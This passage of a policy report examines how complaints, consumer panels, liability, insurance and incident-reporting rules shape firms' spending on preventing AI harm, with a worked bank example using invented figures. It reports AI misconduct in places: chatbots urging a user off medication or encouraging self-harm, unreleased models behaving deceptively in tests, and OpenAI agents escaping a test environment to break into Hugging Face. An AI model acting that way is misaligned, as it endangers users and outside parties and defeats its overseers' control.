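A gap in rejections does not by itself prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in ways the data don't record, so Li also looked at defaults. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those it accepts should default less often than white borrowers. Before publication they did, but the difference almost vanished afterwards. The result comes from a single job market paper, written by a researcher seeking a first academic post, and would be more convincing if someone else had reproduced it.

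Other lenders and investors read the complaints too. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*, Dou and three other researchers found that rival banks approved more mortgages where large banks had drawn many complaints, especially about how the large banks assessed applications. The rivals seem to have realised that the large banks were turning away good borrowers. This could help refused applicants even if the bank that refused them never changes. In *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that banks with complaints lost uninsured deposits, the part of a balance that the government does not guarantee, and responded by offering higher interest rates.

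None of these studies measured what banks spent on preventing harm, and none separated decisions made with AI from other decisions. They suggest that publishing complaints can put pressure on banks through lost business, even when nobody is fined. The benefits may be uneven, because where wrongdoing was most likely, minority applicants avoided banks with serious complaints less than white applicants did. Dou and Roh attribute this difference to poorer access to digital information.

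The CFPB's decision in August 2026 may test Li's finding. The reaction that Dou and Roh measured began before any narratives were public, so it could continue without them. If the narratives restrained the large banks, the racial gap in rejections should widen again at those banks but not at smaller ones.

### Complaints about chatbots

Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, but few have done so about AI. For its article *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo obtained all 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the agency had received in about a year. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time.

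Some complaints described ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel and fake ChatGPT sites. Others described bad instructions that made a puppy ill or burned someone's skin. The most serious complaints concerned mental health. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having delusions, that he should stop taking his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for the company.

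FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* described about 200 complaints covering OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many were about usage limits and a lack of customer service. One person said ChatGPT mentioned their name and school again after they had deleted its stored memories. Such a complaint is useful to a developer because a privacy test might miss the fault.

Neither outlet could verify the complaints, and some are weak evidence. Several people quoted statements ChatGPT had generated, which said it had deliberately deceived them or put its brand ahead of their welfare. Their distress may have been real, but a chatbot can produce such a confession simply because the user keeps pressing for one, so these statements don't show how OpenAI designed it.

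The number of complaints understates the harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated at least 10,000 cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. That is more than a hundred times the total number of complaints Gizmodo found, although the two periods only partly overlap.

The FTC does not answer individual complaints. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to choose what to investigate, but did not say whether it was investigating any AI service because of them. When the FTC began its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, parents had already sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers, as Fortune (2025) reported. The lawsuits had drawn far more attention than the complaints.

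On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) links the demands to episodes in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, but not to consumer complaints.

Organised groups can assemble a stronger case than a single user, who would see only her own conversations. In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, an AI companion app. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), they submitted examples of advertisements aimed at teenagers and of design choices that encouraged unhealthy attachment.

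### The European right to complain

Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The complainant does not have to be a customer, so the applicant's husband could use this route. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to compensation.

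An applicant refused credit will have little to complain about under the Act until the duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027. Even then, she will need a reason to suspect a breach. The Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems could help her find one.

The complaint route also depends on where she lives and which system harmed her. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor, so Danes had no national complaint route.

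The Commission's AI Office has its own complaint form for some systems, including ones from Google and Meta. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the form cannot be used to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. A separate channel for reporting those breaches, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), is open to businesses that build products on the models but not to members of the public.

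### How harms disappear from complaints

Harm from AI appears in complaints data only if the person harmed notices it, connects it to AI and takes the trouble to complain. The expected number of complaints about AI is therefore the number of people harmed multiplied by the share who do all three.

In the spending model, the bank wrongly refused 1,500 applicants a year. Suppose one in ten of them, or 150 people, realises that the decision was wrong. If one in five of those, or 30 people, suspects an AI system, and one in ten of those 30 complains to a public body, there are three complaints. The table compares this with two other harms, using invented figures throughout.

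| Harm | People harmed | Notice it | Of those, link it to AI | Of those, complain | Complaints about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misstates loan terms | 1,500 | 60% | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| Wrongful refusal | 1,500 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 3 |
| System misuses a third party's data | 1,500 | 2% | 50% | 2% | 0.3 |

The chatbot draws 27 times as many complaints as the refusals. But if each misstatement costs a customer $20 and each refusal costs an applicant $2,000, the chatbot causes $30,000 of harm and the refusals cause $3 million. A bank that divided its safety budget in proportion to complaints would spend nearly all of it on the chatbot.

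Some of the missing complaints are recorded as ordinary complaints about loans. If the 120 applicants who notice a wrongful refusal but don't suspect AI complain at the same rate, they add 12 of these. A regulator could identify them by asking the bank which decisions had involved a model. Searching the database would not find the other 1,350 applicants, who never realised that anything had gone wrong.

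Complaints can also rise when a bank becomes more honest about using AI. If it told every refused applicant that a model had scored her, all 150 who noticed a mistake would know about the AI, and 15 would complain about it instead of three. The bank would look five times worse even though it had harmed no more people. Complaints can also fall by chance. A bank that averages three a year will receive none in about one year out of twenty.

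Li's figures suggest that real complaints about discrimination are also scarce. Each year the database published 700 to 900 mortgage narratives that mentioned discrimination. If publication did help 14,000 more minority households a year get mortgages, there was at most one such complaint for every 15 of those households. The true ratio was probably lower, since some of the complaints concerned interest rates or service, and the rejection gap did not close completely.

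Like incident records, complaints also miss vacancies that never open and catastrophes that have not happened yet.

### Panels with a legal role and panels that meet once

A consumer panel can discuss harms that its members have not suffered or could not have detected alone. The strongest panels are permanent bodies required by law. For example, British law requires the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, to maintain a Financial Services Consumer Panel. The FCA must consider the panel's advice and publish responses from time to time.

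The law requires the panel to fairly represent private individuals who use financial services or may be thinking of using them, including first-time loan applicants. Most of its members have professional experience of consumer issues, and they can raise a subject again if the FCA ignores them at first. They have no power over the FCA's budget or a bank's.

A citizens' jury, by contrast, brings together ordinary people for a few days to consider one question, and then disbands. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, held two juries on how far organisations should explain decisions made with AI. The juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors heard from experts and considered cases from medicine, recruitment and criminal justice.

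The jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation when an AI system was diagnosing a stroke or matching a kidney to a patient, but they cared more about explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. A rejected job candidate, like a refused borrower, needs reasons to challenge the decision or do better next time. In their 2020 guidance, the two organisations made "consider context" one of four principles, in line with the juries' answers, but companies could still decide how much to spend on following it. The organisers had also chosen the question, so the jurors could rank accuracy against explanation but could not say that some other risk mattered more than either.

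### Consultations run by AI companies

When an AI company runs a consultation, it chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The organisers chose participants to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them.

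The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They placed more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less social bias in a standard test and did as well as the second in language and mathematics.

The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller. In March 2024 the company announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. This is an unusually clear example of a public suggestion reaching a commercial AI system, but it is a single principle out of a much longer list, and the participants had no say over how much the company spent on testing or other protections.

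OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways for the public to influence how AI behaves. It said at the start that the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions.

### What panels add to complaints

Complaints can show a bank that its chatbot misstates loan terms and how the mistake happens, but not how many good borrowers the bank turns away. A panel of applicants could ask the bank to find that out by approving a few marginal applications at random, as the South African lender did.

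In the spending model, a consumer panel's discovery raises spending much more when outsiders can act on it. If a panel corrected the bank's estimate of its wrongful refusals, the bank would raise its spending on them only to $46,000. If the bank also published its error rate, and lost business raised its share of the harm from 10% to 20%, it would spend $219,000.

One objection to panels is that a few dozen people cannot represent everyone. If an organiser fills 18 seats by lottery, a group that makes up 5% of the population will have no member on the panel about 40% of the time. Organisers can reserve seats for groups they expect to be affected and pay members so that people on low incomes can attend. How much the problem matters also depends on the panel's task. A single refused applicant can point out a risk the bank has overlooked, but deciding how heavily to weigh that risk against others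 requires a much broader group. Complainants are usually less representative than a carefully chosen panel.

A second objection is capture, in which the organisation a panel should challenge gains control of it. The FCA appoints the members of its own consumer panel, although the Treasury must approve the appointment or dismissal of the chair. An AI company that selects the participants, the background material and the question has even more influence. Complaint systems have a similar problem. Credit repair firms seem to have filled the CFPB's system with complaints that served their business. Independent appointments and published advice make capture harder, but a panel that depends on a company for information will struggle to notice what the company leaves out.

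Critics also suspect that companies consult people mainly for publicity. A company could answer them by committing, before the panel meets, to publish every recommendation, explain each rejection, and report what it spent on the rest. It could also let the panel allocate a fixed part of the safety budget. If a bank gave a panel of applicants $100,000 a year for testing, that would be far less than most banks spend on security, but more than twice the $46,000 that the well-informed bank in the model chooses to spend on wrongful refusals.

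## Liability and insurance

Complaints and consumer panels can show a bank that it is turning away good borrowers, but the bank may still find it cheaper to carry on. Legal liability makes carrying on more expensive. In the spending model, the bank bore 10% of the harm from wrongful refusals and spent $46,000 on preventing them. If it also had to pay damages for another 20% of the harm, it would spend $320,000 on prevention, and the expected harm would fall from $2.5 million to about $830,000.

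The bank also pays lawyers' fees, even in cases it wins, which raises its share of the losses. The fees give it a reason to avoid lawsuits as well as harm, and some ways of avoiding lawsuits, such as a longer disclaimer, don't make anyone safer.

### Negligence and strict liability

If victims could always prove their cases and collect compensation, a deployer would have reason to take sensible precautions whether it was liable only for harm caused by its carelessness (negligence) or for any harm it caused (strict liability). Strict liability would also make it consider whether to use AI at all, because it would sometimes have to pay even when it had been careful.

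Strict liability and negligence differ more when harm is hard to prove. Suppose a clinic's chatbot causes $300,000 of injuries in an average year, and $60,000 of testing would cut that to $100,000. Patients can prove that the chatbot caused their injury half of the time. Under strict liability, testing saves the clinic $100,000 in damages, so it tests. Under negligence, patients must also prove that the clinic was careless. If they can do so in 30% of the cases where they can prove the cause, skipping the tests costs the clinic only $45,000 in damages, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. But if they could do so in more than two-thirds of those cases, negligence would give the clinic a stronger incentive to test than strict liability, because a careful clinic would pay no damages.

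Under either rule, the victim must prove what caused the harm. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Epilepsy can kill even people who take their medication, so the parents may have to show that the schedule caused her death. They are probably better able to prove the cause than a rejected loan applicant, who has no record of how the bank's model scored her.

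Strict liability has little effect when harm is spread thinly across many people, because few people sue over small losses. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Few of the 1,500 customers who each lost $20 because of the bank's chatbot would spend a day in a tribunal to recover it. A class action can combine such claims, but many American companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator.

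When the harm could exceed the firm's assets, Shavell's analysis favours negligence, though the poorest firms take too little care under either rule.

### How contracts move the losses

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the deployer, the developer or both. The contract between the two companies then affects which one ends up paying. Suppose a bank has to pay $5 million in damages because of a flaw in software it bought, and the contract caps the developer's liability at the annual fee of $200,000. The bank bears 96% of the loss, so it has a strong reason to test the software, but the developer has little reason to fix a flaw that only the developer could have found. The bank could offer a higher fee in exchange for a higher cap, but a small company buying on standard terms can seldom negotiate.

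Developers have made an exception for copyright. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised, on certain conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its systems. These promises reassure customers who fear being sued by well-funded publishers, but they don't help people with discrimination claims.

Courts can require a developer to answer claims from people it has no contract with. Derek Mobley, who applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 the court let other applicants over 40 join an age discrimination claim. Neither decision established that Workday discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a developer could not avoid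 such claims by capping its liability in contracts with employers, because the applicants never signed those contracts, though it could still ask the employers to reimburse it.

### The position in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, so a victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid its liability to victims.

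The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. A wrongly refused loan applicant cannot claim under it, because discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and importers. A bank that only uses a scoring system is outside its scope, but a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

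A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more for a refused credit applicant. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must now rely on her country's own liability rules and on discrimination and data protection law.

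### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of which other users invented. Its founders and dozens of employees left for Google in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The first lawsuit over a user's death came that October.

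| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announces new protections for minors. |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue. The company announces a separate model for teenagers. |
| May 2025 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. |
| September 2025 | More families sue, and the FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect minors. |
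| October 2025 | The company says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. |
| January 2026 | Court filings disclose an agreement to settle with Garcia and other families. |
| October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy. |

The October 2024 protections came too soon after Garcia's complaint to be a response to the complaint itself. The company must have been working on them before she filed it, and may have expected the suit or the press coverage that came with it. The much stricter limit came a year later, after several other pressures had built up. California had just enacted a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

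These explanations are hard to separate from the lawsuits. Garcia's suit produced much of the news coverage, and she testified in the Senate. An analyst who controlled for political pressure would therefore miss one of the main ways her suit could have affected the company.

Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy but probably did not cause it. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs, but that the filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without those costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's figures, the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month by August. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

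The bankruptcy also shows how limited assets weaken liability. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bids were just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and some legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Bankruptcy generally suspends private lawsuits against a company, and people with pending claims must compete with its other creditors for what remains. Garcia had also sued Google, which could afford to pay in full.

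The sale may protect minors in a way that damages could not. Two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Under the terms announced on 2 December, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The buyer may have been responding to the states, or it may not want customers who could bring expensive lawsuits. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

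### OpenAI and parental controls

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They alleged that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue. OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls. |
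| 11 September 2025 | The FTC includes OpenAI in its inquiry into companion chatbots. |
| 16 September 2025 | Adam's father testifies in the Senate. OpenAI says it will try to identify users under 18. |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI releases the parental controls. |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and delusions. |
| June 2026 | Florida sues. |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue separately, in coordination. |

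OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT about five weeks after the Raines sued the company. Parents can use them to restrict when and how a teenager uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI can alert parents if its systems detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI had said in early September that some of this work was already under way, so the suit may have sped up the controls without being the reason for them.

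Meta offers a rough comparison. Neither Garcia nor the Raines had sued it, but it too announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. The press had covered its chatbots' conversations with children, and the FTC had included it in the same inquiry. Meta may have been trying to avoid a suit like the Raines', or all three companies may have been responding to regulators and the press. A better test would compare the safety budgets of many companies under similar public pressure, only some of which had been sued. A new feature doesn't show that a company's total safety spending rose, because the company could have moved engineers from other safety work to build it.

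The litigation against OpenAI has since grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. Courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel. In California, a coordinated proceeding already includes many of the dozen earlier suits brought by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, and the group expects its newest cases to be added.

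The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. If the argument succeeds, companies could honour such pledges or stop making them. If they stopped, outsiders would know even less about safety spending.

Lawsuits can also change products by court order or settlement, even if a company doesn't weigh future damages. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Meta settled during a trial over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors. The case concerned social media, but Bernard and Hendrix find many of the same arguments in the states' suits against OpenAI.

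### Harm to a third party

Customers are unlikely to leave a company because it harmed a stranger, so strangers depend more on the law. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in.

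California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies partly on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that endangers the community. This could help when harm is spread thinly, because the state can sue on everyone's behalf. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. A court can base that sum on what the company gained, which may be easier to measure than the danger to millions of people, most of whom were unharmed.

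*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court has yet to decide whether he is right. OpenAI introduced safeguards before the suit was filed, so the suit cannot have caused them. But Bonta had been investigating since the attack, and OpenAI may have expected a case.

### Evidence from medicine and consumer products

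Research on medical malpractice offers better tests, because legal reforms have changed doctors' liability in some places but not others. Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) studied five American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries in their hospitals then became more common than in comparable states without new caps. This is fairly direct evidence that liability had been making patients safer.

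Frakes and Gruber reached a less favourable conclusion about liability in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but relatives treated there could. Doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care, measured by its cost, to patients who could not sue, and these patients did no worse. Liability therefore led doctors in that setting to provide some care that was defensive.

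The two results are compatible if liability encourages both useful precautions and wasteful ones. Findings on damage caps do conflict, however. Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), found no decline in quality after states introduced caps, but they found signs of improvement where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. If that applies to AI, a clear rule about how a bank must test a credit model could matter more than the size of the damages. Courts have had little time to develop such rules.

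Liability can also make customers less careful. A 1994 law ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that aircraft became less likely to crash after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. The result probably applies better to a professional who can check an AI system's work than to a loan applicant, who has no control over the bank's model.

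The other danger is that firms facing liability will withdraw from the market. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, after a manufacturer of defective jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that new patents for implants fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices.

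A developer of general-purpose AI is in a position similar to DuPont's. It may earn very little from a medical start-up that uses its model, yet be the only defendant with enough money to pay damages. It could respond by testing the model more thoroughly for medical use or by forbidding that use. Whether withdrawal protects the public depends on what people would use instead, since a teenager who loses access to one chatbot may move to a worse one.

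### How insurers could price neglected risks

An insurer that covers many companies can learn from all their accidents and charge careless companies more. Anaesthesia is an encouraging example. In 1985 American anaesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on malpractice claims and found that breathing problems caused many of the worst injuries. Hospitals adopted monitors that measure oxygen in the blood, and some insurers gave discounts to doctors who used them. Better technology would probably have spread anyway, but the insurers had collected evidence that no single hospital had.

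Insurers could also reward companies for taking precautions against some AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells up to $50 million of cover for AI agents and ties it to an audit, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). An insurer must observe a company's precautions before it can reward them, and an audit lets it do that.

But insurers price the claims they expect to pay, which can be far smaller than the harm. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,500 applicants and three of them win damages, its premium will reflect three claims. Insurance can correct a company's underestimate of its legal losses and make a poor company pay in advance for harm it could not otherwise cover, but premiums don't include harm for which nobody can sue. Catastrophes are also too large for the cover on sale. A $50 million policy would pay for 2.5% of the $2 billion catastrophe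 in the earlier example.

### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, many general liability policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered harm it caused. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a claim only has to arise out of generative AI to be excluded, so a builder who used it for one estimate could lose cover for an accident connected with that estimate.

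By the end of July, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force, according to Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. The headline of Rosanes' later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), goes further than this evidence, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. A lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, said this might stay unclear until policies came up for renewal.

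An insurance exclusion can improve or worsen safety, depending on how rich the company is. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of injuries, and $60,000 of testing would halve that chance. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm. The table assumes that victims can prove their claims and that the premium for full cover equals the claims the insurer expects to pay.

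| Company's assets | Insurance | Company's saving from testing | Does it test? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full cover, premium ignores testing | $0 | No | $10 million |
| $50 million | AI excluded | $100,000 | Yes | $10 million |
| $2 million | Full cover, premium ignores testing | $0 | No | $10 million |
| $2 million | AI excluded | $20,000 | No | $2 million |
| Either | Full cover, premium reflects testing | $100,000 | Yes | $10 million |

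The exclusion leads the rich company to test, because it now bears its own losses. The poor company behaves as before, and its victims lose most of their compensation. Only a premium that reflects testing gives both companies the right incentive, and an insurer that excludes AI offers no such premium.

An insurer that excludes AI losses stops collecting the claims data it would need to set a premium for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that insurers who adopt exclusions are leaving the market with no clear way back, and notes that US regulators had approved over 80% of the exclusion forms. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large reinsurer, instead expects companies to buy the missing cover separately. If they do, insurers will see AI losses more clearly than under silent cover, where policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Munich Re sells AI insurance, so it has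 an interest in that prediction.

Some separate AI cover is available. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists a policy from Armilla with limits of up to $25 million and one that a Munich Re subsidiary launched for small businesses in March 2026. However, Rosanes reports that contractors had no "admitted" replacement, meaning one from an insurer licensed by the state. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when insurers began excluding cyberattacks from general liability policies. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

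The new exclusions affect the bank's insurance for its chatbot more than for its loan refusals. They apply to generative AI, which a conventional credit-scoring model does not use, and to general liability policies, which mostly do not cover financial losses from a refused loan. A claim over a refusal would more likely fall under the bank's professional liability policy, if any policy covered it.

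Governments could require companies to insure against AI harm, but the result would depend on the terms of the requirement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a rule that makes many developers and deployers carry insurance with limits of about $100 million but allows many exclusions. It predicts that competing insurers would make only a modest effort to price the risk in advance and would mostly wait to see what claims came in. Companies could then satisfy the rule with cheap policies that exclude the most serious dangers.

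## Mandatory incident reporting

Victims cannot sue over a harm they never hear about, and insurers cannot price it. A reporting duty requires the firm to tell a regulator what went wrong, whereas news-based databases depend on a journalist finding out. If the duty leads a bank to look for failures in its credit model, the bank may correct its estimate of how common they are. If the regulator then orders a repair or imposes a fine, the bank also bears more of the cost of the harm.

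### What a reporting duty must specify

A legislature has to decide who must report incidents, what triggers a report, when it is due, who sees it and what happens afterward. A poor choice on any of these can defeat the purpose of reporting. For example, if only developers must report, a bank that bought its credit model doesn't have to, and if only physical injury triggers a report, no one has to report a wrongly refused loan.

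Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Commission notice about draft guidance. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warns that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves many terms vague or undefined. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the delay of the high-risk rules to December 2027, Euronews (2025) reported.

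The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The table compares them with four other reporting duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | Who sees the report | What can follow |
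|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or later) | Providers; deployers must alert the provider and the authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Investigation by the provider, repair or withdrawal |
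| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, defined as above | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Orders to reduce the risk, fines |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm; injury from stolen models or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Fines of up to $1 million for failing to report |
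| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| US road-safety order (since 2021, amended in 2025) | 106 named manufacturers and operators | Crashes soon after or while automation was in use | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | NHTSA and, with redactions, the public | Investigation, recall |

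SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require reports from ordinary deployers, such as a hospital or employer that merely uses a powerful model. The road-safety order covers companies that operate automated vehicles, but no other deployers. The EU's high-risk rules will cover the widest range of deployers. For example, a European bank that identifies a serious incident in its credit model will have to tell the provider and the authorities. Those rules will not normally cover the same bank's customer service chatbot, and none of the five sets of rules covers an American bank that scores American applicants.

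Only NHTSA regularly publishes individual incident reports. California exempts such reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. New York's office will also report annually. Under the AI Act, authorities must protect confidential information and do not have to publish the incident reports they receive.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

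NHTSA's order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed, but a human must stay attentive.

A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report a crash if any vehicle needed towing. An unverified allegation is enough to require a report, even if the company learns of it from a lawsuit or the press. Companies that fail to report risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related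 series of violations.

In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a vulnerable road user from one day to five. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also previously had to report every crash of an automated driving system, but they can now omit a minor one if another vehicle struck theirs and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash whose only listed consequence was a tow.

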